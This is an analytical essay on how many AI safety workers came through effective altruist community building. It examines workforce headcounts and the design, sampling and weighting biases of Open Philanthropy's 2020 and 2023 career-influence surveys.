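# How much of the AI safety workforce came through effective altruist community building

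## What is being measured, and in whom

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on them. It got its name in Oxford in 2011. Its early members worked mostly on global poverty, farmed animal welfare and threats to humanity's survival, and from the mid-2010s more and more of them turned to one such threat, advanced artificial intelligence. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* argues roughly that people will probably build AI systems with long-term goals, that such systems may seek power to reach those goals, and that they could end up permanently disempowering humanity.

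80,000 Hours started in 2011 as a career-advice service within effective altruism (EA), covering many causes. In 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Plaut, an AI safety researcher, thought it defensible to rank AGI as by far the most important issue, but regretted the decision as a step away from treating EA as an open question. The change makes it harder to count the careers that came through EA community building, because the advice 80,000 Hours gives in 2026 looks much more like recruitment for AI safety than its 2015 advice, which was EA community building on any definition.

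EA community building brings people into effective altruism or deepens their involvement, through work such as student groups, conferences and career advice. AI safety field-building recruits or trains people for AI safety directly, without going through effective altruism. Before 2022, students interested in AI safety would usually have found it in an EA group. Students then began to set up groups devoted only to AI safety; Harvard's AI Safety Student Team was an early example. Kairos, a small organisation, now trains and supports the organisers of such groups at many universities. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the main funder of both kinds of recruitment.

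People often move between EA community building and AI safety field-building. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a survey of what organisations in the field need, Zurek (2026) describes moving into field-building from a role organising an EA community, and names EA organisers as the closest thing to an outside supply of field-builders. So a researcher who has never attended an EA meeting can still enter the field through an AI safety course that exists because of people effective altruism recruited.

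### Who belongs to the workforce

The AI safety workforce, broadly defined, is everyone paid to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, whether in technical research, policy or supporting roles. A few dozen people worked on these risks full time in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, and more than a thousand did by 2025.

The best-documented figure for 2022 comes from Hilton (2023), *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for 80,000 Hours. Hilton estimated about 400 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance or advocacy.

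Hilton got there by making three separate estimates and taking their geometric mean:

| Starting point | Technical research: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy: mean (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, adapted to include a share of university research | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
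| A count by Stephen McAleese, organisation by organisation | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

The estimate that included a share of university research put the technical workforce at two to three times the size the others did. Hilton spent about two days on the exercise and described it as full of subjective calls, several of which directly affect how large EA's share of the field looks. Hilton left out people still training for the work, engineers building systems that safety researchers might use but that were mainly for something else, people working on AI ethics or other risks that touched existential risk only indirectly, and people whose job was building effective altruism. Nearly everyone in that last group came through EA, so a count that includes them, as Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey did, will show a higher EA share.

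Whether support staff are counted affects the result even more. Besides the 400 direct workers, Hilton guessed that there were about 800 people in complementary roles, with a very wide interval (2 to 2,357). If, for illustration, 60% of the direct workers and 25% of the support staff came through effective altruism, the EA share would be 60% of direct workers alone but 37% of the two groups combined. It is hard to say whether support staff do have weaker ties to effective altruism, and the answer probably depends on the job. Zurek reports that organisations can usually hire for finance and legal work from outside the AI safety community but tend to fill programme management posts from within it.

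80,000 Hours takes its 2025 figure from McAleese's updated count. McAleese searched for organisations working on AI safety, partly with an AI research tool, then looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn presence and published work, and settled on a number by judgement. The total was about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. McAleese's 2022 figures were 300 technical and 100 non-technical. Some of the rise comes from the later list including organisations that the earlier one missed, but that doesn't explain most of it. Non-technical work seems to have grown faster than technical work.

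Part of the growth came from government bodies that did not exist before 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation make up about 135 of the 1,100. University staff are harder to count. The list included 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, though one of its researchers would have said 18. It also included 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a researcher thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the relevant risks. The list omits academics who work on safety outside organisations labelled as working on it.

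Estimates differ most for the companies that build the most advanced models. McAleese put the number of technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at about 85, counting only teams that work full time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Olson (2026) made her own rough estimate in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of the column, gives her estimate as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI. Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 would increase the estimated size of the whole field by about a quarter. However, the digest does not define a safety job. The definition matters because testing models for flaws, policing users' abuse and studying alignment (how to make an AI system pursue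 the goals its developers intend) are different occupations, and people may well come to them by different routes.

Zurek surveyed the published material in spring 2026 and found no dependable count yet for that year across all kinds of institution. Anyone converting a survey percentage into a number of people therefore has to use the 2025 total or guess.

### Four questions about the same people

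"How much of the field came from effective altruism (EA)?" can mean at least four things: how many workers had contact with EA, how many say it mattered to their path, how many would not be in the field without it, and how much sooner it brought in those who would have come anyway.

Consider a hypothetical group of 100 people who all took their first AI safety jobs exactly five years ago. Seventy of them have had some contact with effective altruism (EA), through an 80,000 Hours article, a conference, or a student group, but ten of those 70 had it only after they were already working in the field. When asked what shaped their careers, 40 of the 100 name EA as important. Without any EA community building, 15 of the 100 would never have entered the field, 20 would have entered two years later, and 65 would have entered on the same day.

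The EA share is 70% if we count workers who had contact with EA community building, 40% if we count those who say they came through it, and 15% if we count those who would not otherwise be in the field. Another 20 people would have entered anyway but did so sooner because of it, so we measure that effect in years of work. Together they gained 40 years, or 8% of the 500 years the whole group has worked.

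All of these numbers are correct, but you can't work out the others from any one of them. People who sincerely say that EA mattered to them may have had another way into the field, through a friend, a university course or the news. Conversely, one of the 15 might be a researcher who never met an effective altruist but whose fellowship would not have existed without EA money and organisers. That researcher would truthfully answer "no" to questions about both contact and influence.

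The date of the comparison also matters. In the example everyone started five years ago, so the 20 people who would have arrived two years later without EA would be in the field by now anyway. Had all hundred started last year, those 20 would still be missing, and removing EA would reduce the present workforce by 35 people instead of 15. Because so many people in the field arrived recently, a good part of what looks like extra workers may be people who would have joined later anyway.

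BlueDot Impact's courses illustrate the gap between contact and counterfactual impact. BlueDot has taught AI safety since 2021, which makes it field-building rather than EA community building, but the same arithmetic applies. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. Assuming that the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people around 10% more likely to join the field, 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. Unlike the count of people working in the field, this estimate depends on the 10% assumption, which 80,000 Hours considers reasonable but does not claim to have measured.

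A programme's count of its alumni in AI safety may use a much broader definition of an AI safety job than the field headcount it is divided by. Dividing BlueDot's nearly 1,000 alumni by McAleese's 1,100 workers would imply that nine in ten people in AI safety had taken a BlueDot course, which is not believable. More likely, BlueDot's total includes many jobs that McAleese's list leaves out, and the field grew between the two counts.

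None of these measures includes people whom effective altruism put off. Someone who went to one meeting, disliked it and went into another line of work will not appear in any survey of the AI safety workforce. 80,000 Hours thinks such losses are rare, though it concedes that they are hard to study and that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage. If such losses are common, the net contribution is lower than even a perfect survey of the workforce would show.

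### The people in the field and the people arriving

Each of the four questions can be asked about everyone now working in the field or only about the people who joined in a given year, and the two shares can move in opposite directions. Suppose that 240 people in a workforce of 400 (60%) came through effective altruism (EA). The next year 200 people join, 40 of them (20%) through EA, so the workforce grows to 600 and the EA share falls to 47%. The year after that, 300 people join, 90 of them (30%) through EA. The EA share among entrants has risen, but the share of the whole workforce has fallen again, to 41%.

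Each new group of entrants moves the share of the workforce with EA ties toward the group's own share. If EA ties are less common among entrants than in the existing workforce, the overall share falls, even if the entrants' share is rising. If they are more common among entrants, the overall share can keep rising while the entrants' share falls. Departures also affect the overall share. If workers with EA ties stay in the field longer than others do, their share of the workforce can rise while their share of entrants falls.

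The number of people entering AI safety may now be large compared with the whole existing workforce. In 2026, Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships, the short training programmes through which most researchers now enter the field. 80,000 Hours reports that Kairos and Constellation (a research and training centre) put the year's total at around 2,000 research fellows and 300 others. Many fellows will not take jobs in the field, and someone who completes two fellowships may be counted twice. But if even a third of them stayed, they would equal well over half of McAleese's figure for the 2025 workforce, and a share measured before they joined would describe a different population.

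There is no good record of past intakes to compare with these numbers. McAleese's 2025 analysis includes a curve of the field's size since 2010, but the curve uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is shown with 30 safety researchers in 2010. The curve therefore cannot show when or how people joined the field.

The routes into the field may also be changing. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes how existential risk from AI, once a preoccupation of a small circle in the San Francisco Bay Area, moved to the centre of public conversation in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views. Students who first heard of the subject that week did not need an EA group to introduce them to it. Nobody yet knows how many such people will go on to work in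 AI safety. Open Philanthropy surveyed people in the field in 2020 and 2023, so all its respondents had entered it well before then.

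## Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of 217 people

Between September and November 2020, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people how they had come to the work they were doing or hoped to do. Zabel led the funder's grantmaking for EA community building. She and Rose wanted to know which programmes had helped such people, so that they could make better grants.

The survey covered "longtermist priority work", Open Philanthropy's loose term for anything that the staff on its longtermist side ranked highly. (Longtermists give great moral weight to how the far future goes.) In practice this was mostly work on AI risk, biosecurity, and growing the EA community.

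### Who got an invitation

Rose and Zabel asked well-connected people in technical AI safety, biosecurity, community building and several other fields to suggest people to survey, rather than letting people sign up. Zabel then adjusted the list after hearing from colleagues and a few more advisors.

Open Philanthropy's ideal invitee met four conditions. First, they did longtermist priority work or were interested in doing it. Second, the funder or its advisors thought their career had high expected value. Third, the funder or its advisors had formed that view, or had raised their estimate a lot, since mid-2017. Fourth, the invitee knew EA and neighbouring ideas well enough, or had a close enough tie to the funder or someone else in the community, that a long and personal questionnaire wouldn't seem odd to them. Open Philanthropy also included a few people who didn't meet all four.

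Advisors were to name someone as having "high expected value" only if they would spend at least a few hours a year helping that person, and would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than see the person magically barred from the field. Rose expected advisors to interpret this standard in quite different ways.

Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) filled in the form. Each could take $200 or direct it to a charity. Rose had told them to expect the form to take two hours, but many needed much longer, and Rose later guessed that it took about three. Open Philanthropy could see who gave each answer, and it was one of the organisations respondents had to rate.

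With a 90% response rate, the people who declined can have caused little bias, although invitees on the fringes of the funder's network may have been less likely to answer. The choice of whom to invite caused much more. A machine learning researcher who took up AI safety in 2018 without ever meeting an effective altruist, and whom nobody in Open Philanthropy's circle knew, had almost no chance of being invited. Most respondents would have had contact with EA whether EA supplied a tenth of the AI safety workforce or nine tenths, so none of the survey's percentages can be used as EA's share of the field. They can only help compare influences among people whom the funder already valued and mostly knew.

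Rose and Zabel wanted recent entrants, because they cared most about what programmes were doing at the time, but they only partly succeeded. The median respondent first came across EA or related ideas in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy. People seem to have come to an advisor's attention two to four years after that. Rose calls this "medium recency". Someone who had worked on AI risk steadily since 2010 would probably not have qualified, and advisors would probably not yet have thought of someone who had discovered the subject in 2019. The respondents therefore don't represent the whole 2020 workforce or a single year's intake.

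### How many of them worked on AI

Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, sorted respondents by the work they seemed likely to aim for in the medium term, based on their stated career plans and what the funder already knew about them. The three AI categories were technical work, policy, and a miscellaneous one for jobs such as AI forecasting. Many respondents were young, and Rose put a large group in a category for people with unclear plans, some of whom might never do longtermist work. About 15% of respondents had clear interest or experience in two or more causes. Rose chose one category for each of them and considered many of these choices arguable.

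The three AI categories together therefore give the share of respondents who seemed to be heading for AI work, not the share who had jobs in it. They could include an undergraduate with firm plans and leave out someone already doing relevant work but undecided about the future. AI was still clearly prominent among respondents. Asya Bergal writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the respondents to this survey and a similar one in 2023 included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and recruiting organisations in AI, and promising people early in their careers.

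The scores for what influenced people combine answers from all these groups, such as AI researchers, biosecurity researchers and community builders. Including the community builders makes EA influences look stronger.

### Four ways of asking what mattered

Rose and Zabel first asked respondents an open question about what, from their teenage years onward, had raised their expected positive impact on the world above the default for people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. Rose and Zabel told them to think broadly and not to limit themselves to EA. Respondents then chose their top factors, the four items on their list that had mattered most.

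Respondents saw only later a list of 34 "influences" from EA and its surroundings, grouped into organisations, written works, and discussion platforms, which covered online forums as well as local and student groups. They rated how much each one had helped or hindered them, then named the three that had helped most. Open Philanthropy calculated four measures from all of these answers.

| Measure | What respondents did | List shown? | What the percentage is a share of |
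|---|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Chose the four most important things from their own notes | No | All top factors that anyone listed |
| Free-text mentions | Wrote down anything that had helped, large or small | No | All respondents |
| Top influences | Named the three most helpful influences | Yes | All influences that anyone named |
| Impact points | Rated every influence they had dealt with | Yes | All points that respondents gave |

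Rose used some judgement in turning free-text answers into numbers, such as treating "Finding 80K online" and "80,000 Hours" as the same answer. If someone named their 80,000 Hours coaching, Rose usually gave half the credit to 80,000 Hours and half to the coach.

All four measures are based on what people say influenced them. In the open question, Open Philanthropy asked respondents not to worry yet about whether something else would have had the same effect. It asked about that later in the form, but none of the four measures uses those answers. "Expected positive impact" also differs from entry into a field. A top factor could be a mentor who made someone a better researcher two years after they joined, or a parent who taught them to care about strangers.

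An answer of "slightly helped" is worth 1 impact point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10. The matching answers for hindrance are worth −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could use each of the two extreme answers only three times, to keep generous raters from dominating the results. They could also tick more than one answer for the same influence, and Rose then took the average. For example, someone who ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" contributed (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point.

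Rose also gave each respondent a weight, meant to reflect the value of their career. If s(r, i) is the score that respondent r gave to influence i, and w(r) is that respondent's weight, then the share of the points that goes to influence i is:

share(i) = [sum over all r of w(r) × s(r, i)] ÷ [sum over all r and all j of w(r) × s(r, j)]

Here j runs through every influence, including any that respondents wrote in themselves. Setting every weight to 1 gives the unweighted share.

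Suppose that only three people answered and that they rated only two things, a student group and a research institute:

| Respondent | Weight | Student group | Research institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Helped a lot: 10 | Slightly helped: 1 |
| B | 10 | Helped: 3 | Slightly hindered and helped: 1 |
| C | 100 | Slightly helped: 1 | Helped a lot: 10 |
| Unweighted total | | 14 (54%) | 12 (46%) |
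| Weighted total | | 230 (18%) | 1,020 (82%) |

Two of the three people got more from the student group, and the group scores slightly higher in the unweighted count. With weights, the result depends almost entirely on respondent C.

### Where the weights came from

The weights are meant to measure expected good, so that two people with a weight of 50 together represent as much as one person with a weight of 100. Rose and Zabel took career histories and plans from the survey answers and collected comments from advisors who knew the respondents. One advisor then weighted all 217 people, usually without knowing much about them. Other advisors gave their own weights where they disagreed, and Rose and Zabel converted the numbers to a common scale and averaged them. Most people ended up below 100, and a few far above it.

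Open Philanthropy acknowledges that its weighting of respondents was rough. People who had done longtermist priority work for longer tended to get higher weights because they had had more time to do impressive things. Open Philanthropy gave the same weight to six respondents who worked there or were close to the organization, to avoid the awkwardness of ranking them. As a check, Rose reran the analysis without the about 30% of respondents weighted at 25 or less, and the main results hardly changed.

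Weighting the respondents made a moderate difference to the results. In general, things that had helped many respondents had also helped many of the highly weighted ones. The clearest exception was OpenAI, which did much better with weights than without because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that working there had increased their impact. They answered before the group that founded Anthropic left OpenAI. Weighting also changed the order of the top factors a good deal.

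The unweighted results are the better guide to how many people came through EA community building, because they count each respondent equally. The weights add further judgments from the same circle that chose the respondents. Rose prefers the weighted results because some weighting makes sense for a funder that wants to do as much good as possible with a grant.

### What the respondents credited

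The 217 respondents listed 867 top factors in total. About 38% of these were one of the 34 influences or a specific person. Another 11% were clearly connected with EA or its surroundings but too general to assign, such as "EA community". Rose adjusted the combined 49% to about 45–50%, because some of the specific people, who accounted for 0 to 5 percentage points, had nothing to do with EA. The remaining factors were things like a supportive family, an open mind or medical school.

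The percentage is a share of the influences listed, not of the respondents, so it doesn't show that half of the respondents came through EA. It would be 50% if every respondent had named two EA influences and two others, but also if half of them had named four EA influences and the other half none. The published total is consistent with either pattern, or anything in between.

The category is also wider than EA community building. The survey's definition of "EA/EA-adjacent ideas" included longtermism, work on global catastrophic risks, and some ideas from the rationalists, a community that formed around the forum LessWrong and its interest in clear reasoning. Rose classed ten of the 34 influences as rationalist or close to it. Someone who reached AI safety through LessWrong and was never interested in effective altruism would add to the 45–50%. So would an OpenAI employee who credited OpenAI,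 though a job at an AI company isn't really community building. The share from student groups, conferences and career advice must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

Among the 34 influences, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, written works 20–30% and discussion platforms 10–20%, depending on the measure. Only the "top factors" measure allows a fair comparison with individuals whom respondents had dealt with directly. On that measure, organisations received roughly 40%, individuals 30%, written works 15% and discussion platforms 10%. A few individuals received as much credit as whole organisations, through their advice and introductions, although this finding rests on a single question and small numbers.

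The influences that did well on most of the measures were:

- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), mainly because of its EA Global and EAGx conferences
- local and university EA groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford
- the writings of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI and wrote *Superintelligence*
- the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential author on AI risk
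- the writings of the philosopher Peter Singer

OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, matched these on some measures and fell well behind on others. Rose did not publish full rankings, partly out of concern that readers would judge the low scorers more harshly than the evidence justified.

No single influence got more than 10% of the impact points, and the highest-scoring influence got about 40 times as many as the lowest. Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few programmes were more than 100 times as important as the others, but after seeing the answers they shifted towards thinking that importance was more evenly spread. The method may partly explain this result, since respondents could give an influence at most 10 points, however decisive it had been.

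Many respondents first came across the ideas without any programme. Open Philanthropy traced each person's first contact and found that another person had played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%). A friend, partner or relative was central in about a quarter of all cases. This was the most common route, though no one introducer came up more than twice, and a programme may still have recruited the introducers themselves. Other respondents found the 80,000 Hours website (four of them by searching for something about careers that do good), attended a philosophy class, or read the blog Wait But Why.

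### A few old student groups

Of the 217 respondents, 155 had some contact with a local EA group, and they mentioned 66 different groups. Open Philanthropy calculated impact points for each group separately. It compared respondents' ratings with the rest of their answers and changed the rating in eight cases where the two did not fit.

| Groups | Share of all group impact, unweighted | Share, weighted |
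|---|---|---|
| The ten highest-scoring groups of any kind | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at 15 top-ranked universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

These are shares of the credit that went to groups, which was only part of the total. Groups at four universities got close to half of the groups' share, and groups at most of the other top-ranked universities got very little. Rose concluded that places such as Princeton and MIT might have room for much more.

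That could be right, but age is an obvious confounder. The groups at the four leading universities were much older than some of the others, which only started in 2016 or later, and respondents needed several years to go from first contact to a nomination. A group that began in 2017 could have done excellent work and received almost no credit in the 2020 survey. The selection of respondents also matters, because about 61% of them had studied at one of the 15 top-ranked universities, and the advisors who nominated them may have known more people from those places. Oxford had a further advantage because FHI was there and drew graduate students who already cared about the subject.

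A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited. Some said that organising had drawn them further in, which is a real and probably important effect. But founders can't have discovered EA through a group they started. The group scores would be a better measure of how many workers groups brought in if the survey had separated the people a group recruited from the people who built it.

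### Asking with a list and without one

The two halves of the form gave noticeably different answers. On the weighted measures, the ranks of two influences moved like this:

| Influence | Rank without a list (top factors, free-text mentions) | Rank with a list (top influences, impact points) |
|---|---|---|
| Local and student EA groups | First, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours | Fourth or seventh |
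| Open Philanthropy | 13th or 15th | First or second |

The same people completed both halves of the survey, usually in one sitting or within a few days. When answering from memory, they named groups more often than anything else on the list and hardly ever named Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy ranked first once they were shown its name.

Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves. They had named one of the 34 influences as a top factor in their lives, but when choosing their top influences from the list, they left it out and picked another that they hadn't named as a top factor. Both answers can't be right, since an influence ranked above everything else in someone's life should also rank above the others on the list.

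Open Philanthropy gives several possible reasons. A person who sees an organisation's name and the question "did this help you?" may answer the easier question of whether they like the organisation. But a list can also remind people of help they had forgotten. Open Philanthropy's own result is harder to interpret because respondents knew it would read their answers, and some may have credited it for the programmes it paid for. That isn't unreasonable, but it counts the same help twice if they also credited the programmes. Rose advises readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's rank.

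Rose is by default more suspicious of the answers people gave with the list in front of them, because the list could work like a leading question, but recommends giving the four measures about equal weight. That is sensible for comparing 80,000 Hours with CFAR, but works less well for judging how much EA mattered altogether. The list contained almost nothing from outside EA and its surroundings, and write-ins made up just 6% of the top influences, so those answers can only show how credit was split among the listed items. Even if EA had barely mattered to anyone, the shares of the 34 influences would still have added up to nearly 100%. Only the two measures from the open question allow EA to be compared with influences such as mothers, medical schools and natural curiosity.

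Even the open question involved some prompting, because respondents knew that a funder of EA community building was asking, and they had just written a short account of how they came to longtermist work. This may have made them more likely to think of EA and raised the 45–50% figure, though nobody knows by how much. It would have been useful to compare these answers with answers to the same question from a sender with no link to EA.

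Rose's list of influences seems to have been good. In their open answers, respondents named no missing influence from EA or its surroundings that was important to many of them. The closest was Wait But Why, which mattered a lot to only a few respondents.

### Successes, mostly from 2015 to 2018

Rose's main reservation is that the survey mostly covers people for whom things worked out. It has very little on those who started towards longtermist work and turned away, or who might have started under different conditions. Some respondents reported harm, but answers about hindrance made up less than 10% of the impact points for all but a few influences. Rationalist organisations and writings drew negative reactions more often than other influences, even when their overall score was high. Respondents' satisfaction with the EA community averaged about 7.5 out of 10.

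The survey's timing is another limit. Rose thinks that most of the influences it recorded had their effect between 2015 and 2018, though the data on this are not clean. BlueDot's courses and most AI safety groups did not exist yet. EA community building had few rivals then as a way into AI safety, so the survey's rankings can't be applied to people who arrived later.

Some of the numbers are also small. CEA, CFAR and FHI ranked third, fourth and fifth among the unweighted top factors, but fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents listed each one, so a handful of different answers would have changed the order. Rose did no significance tests, reasoning that there were too few data for them to help much. One reader replied that the survey could support more statistics than Rose supposed, because each person had rated many influences, and ten ratings from each of 200 people would make 2,000 data points.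 That would help distinguish one influence from another, but it would not correct for any bias in who was invited to take the survey.

Memory is a problem for any survey of this kind. When Open Philanthropy asked respondents for the best age at which they could have heard of EA, the average answer was 16, about four or five years younger than they had been when they did hear of it. Rose took this as some evidence for reaching out to high schools, but noted that people may remember their younger selves as closer to their present views than they were, or may like to think they were always receptive. Both tendencies could also distort people's accounts of what changed their careers. They may give a student group too little credit if they believe they were always going to work on AI risk, or too much if they like to see their career change as a conversion.

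Open Philanthropy also had a stake in the answers, because it was judging its own past grants. Leaders of 80,000 Hours, CEA, CFAR, FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, commented on the design of a survey that asked about their own organisations, and some of the advisors who nominated respondents worked at organisations on the list. In 2022, Claire Zabel reported in *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that the team had become more confident in its past grants and now spent less time on evaluation and more on creating new things to fund. Its commitments had grown from about $17 million in 2019 to $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. Among the reasons, Zabel cited research, some of it unpublished, suggesting that the grants were mostly bringing in promising people at reasonable rates. The 2020 survey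 could not have shown a rate on its own, because it did not count people the same programmes had reached who went on to do something else.

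## The 2023 survey of 329 people, published in 2026

In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a second, similar survey, asking people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed fairly likely to, what had shaped their careers. Asya Bergal, who works on the funder's capacity-building team, published the main results in a post in March 2026. "Capacity building" is the funder's term for EA community building and AI safety field-building together. The team has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In the post, Bergal urges more people to take jobs in capacity building and cites the survey as evidence that deliberate efforts can change careers in large and predictable ways.

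### Who answered and what they named

As in 2020, some of the respondents were not yet doing the work in question, and some were recruiters for the field.

Open Philanthropy found these people in what Bergal calls an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building work themselves. In one question, it asked them to list, without prompts, the four influences they thought had been most important to their current career path. Some gave answers like "my partner" or "inherent curiosity".

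In all, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. These are some of the influences they listed most often, in categories that Bergal describes as somewhat subjective:

| Influence | People who named it | Share of the 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
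| Writing by Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Writing by Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, on existential risk | 12 | 4% |
| Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory that also ran training camps | 9 | 3% |
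| MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with AI safety researchers | 6 | 2% |
| An online course in AI safety | 5 | 2% |

Redwood, MATS and the online course, all of which dealt only with AI safety, got 20 mentions in total, compared with 104 for 80,000 Hours and the EA conferences. Bergal notes that the survey mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just starting, so few people could have gone through it and into a career by the time they answered. The gap therefore doesn't mean the AI safety programmes were worse at recruiting.

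### What the 60% includes and leaves out

The 60% includes some people who had no help from EA community building and leaves out some who did, so it is neither the share of the field that came through effective altruism nor a minimum or maximum for that share.

A respondent who named only MATS or a Redwood training camp could count towards the 60% without ever attending an EA event. The capacity-building team's support in 2023 included career coaching, media production, research mentorship, help with changing careers and university groups (Berger, 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*). Only some of this was EA community building.

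The 82 people who named a university group may have meant one about effective altruism, longtermism, rationality or a single cause, and the published results don't separate these. One Open Philanthropy fellowship, which paid student organisers about $5.9 million between 2022 and 2024, was open to organisers of all four kinds.

The 60% may also understate effective altruism's influence. It covers only programmes and organisations, so it leaves out anyone whose only EA influence was a book. MacAskill, Singer and Ord got 43 mentions between them. It also leaves out people who credited a friend they had made through effective altruism, or a programme that another funder paid for. Respondents could list only four influences, so a student group that came fifth would not appear.

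The published counts put only very loose limits on the share of respondents who named something clearly belonging to EA. The share is at least 20%, because that many named 80,000 Hours. It would be 75%, or 246 people, if every university group was an EA group and nobody named more than one of the following: a university group, 80,000 Hours, an EA conference, CEA (which ran the conferences), the EA Forum, or the writings of MacAskill, Singer or Ord. Neither extreme is plausible, but the published table doesn't show where the true share lies between them.

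Respondents reported what they considered important, which can differ from what they needed. Julian Hazell, who makes AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, names two programmes as very important inputs but thinks he would probably have reached the field eventually without them. Someone with the same history could correctly list both programmes among their top four.

### Percentages of people and percentages of answers

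The 2023 survey's 60% is a share of respondents, while Open Philanthropy's 2020 figure of 45–50% is a share of all the factors listed, so the difference between them does not show that EA's influence grew.

If 100 people each list four influences and 60 of them name at least one funded programme, funded programmes could make up anywhere from 15% of the 400 listings (if each of the 60 names only one) to 60% (if all four of their influences are funded programmes).

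Converting a share of respondents into a share of listings is easier for a single influence, because each person presumably named it only once. In 2020 nearly everyone gave four answers. If the same was true in 2023, the 329 respondents made about 1,316 listings. University groups, named by 25% of respondents, then got about 6% of the listings, 80,000 Hours (20% of respondents) got 5%, and the EA conferences (12%) got 3%.

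The categories differ as well. The 2020 figure included books and vague answers like "EA community", but the 2023 figure covers only what one team was funding. The questions also differ, since the 2020 one was about a person's expected positive impact and the 2023 one was about their career path.

For a few influences, we can compare the share of respondents who named them in each survey. Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents in 2020 (7%) named CEA as a top factor, mainly for its conferences, and 12% named the conferences in 2023. The share naming the Future of Humanity Institute fell from a similar level in 2020 to 3% in 2023. Conferences may have become more important, but Open Philanthropy chose the two groups of respondents so differently that the change could just as easily come from who answered.

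### Finding respondents through the programmes

The biggest problem with the 60% figure is probably how Open Philanthropy found its respondents. An organisation asked to suggest people for a survey will tend to think of people it knows, many of whom it will have helped.

Suppose 30% of the people in the field would name a funded programme among their top four influences. A surveyor picks 150 of them at random, and 45 name a programme. The surveyor then gets another 150 names from the programmes. Most are satisfied alumni, and 135 of them (90%) name a programme. The combined result is 180 out of 300, or 60%, which is twice the true share even though everyone answered honestly.

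We can also run the calculation backwards. If a fraction *f* of the sample came through programmes, and a share *q* of those people name a programme, then the share *p* in the whole field satisfies:

0.60 = (1 − *f*) × *p* + *f* × *q*

This assumes that the rest of the sample is a fair draw from the field. Solving for *p* gives:

| Part of the sample found through programmes | True share if 90% of those people name a programme | True share if 75% of them do |
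|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| A quarter | 50% | 55% |
| Two fifths | 40% | 50% |
| Half | 30% | 45% |

Bergal does not say how many of the 329 came through such organisations, so we can't tell which row applies. A random sample of this size would have a sampling error of only about five percentage points either way. Surveying more people in the same way would have reduced the sampling error but not the bias.

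The rest of the sample probably wasn't representative either. People with no link to the funder's circle were presumably harder to find, which would push the 60% up further. Bergal adds that respondents may have had programmes funded by Open Philanthropy in mind because it was running the survey. The team tries to correct for some of these effects in its own use of the data, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

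### How 80,000 Hours repeats the result

Bergal states these caveats beside the table. 80,000 Hours omits them in its guide to field-building careers, where it reports that Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field and that over 60% cited a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in choosing their path.

The guide changes "60%" to "over 60%". It describes the respondents as people "in the field", which in context means AI safety, but they were people who worked on catastrophic risks or might do so in future. The guide doesn't mention that the survey took place in 2023, that some respondents came through capacity-building organisations, or that the 60% refers to projects the surveyor was funding. Its note to the sentence sends readers to the career histories in Bergal's post, and they would have to scroll up from there to find the full survey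 results.

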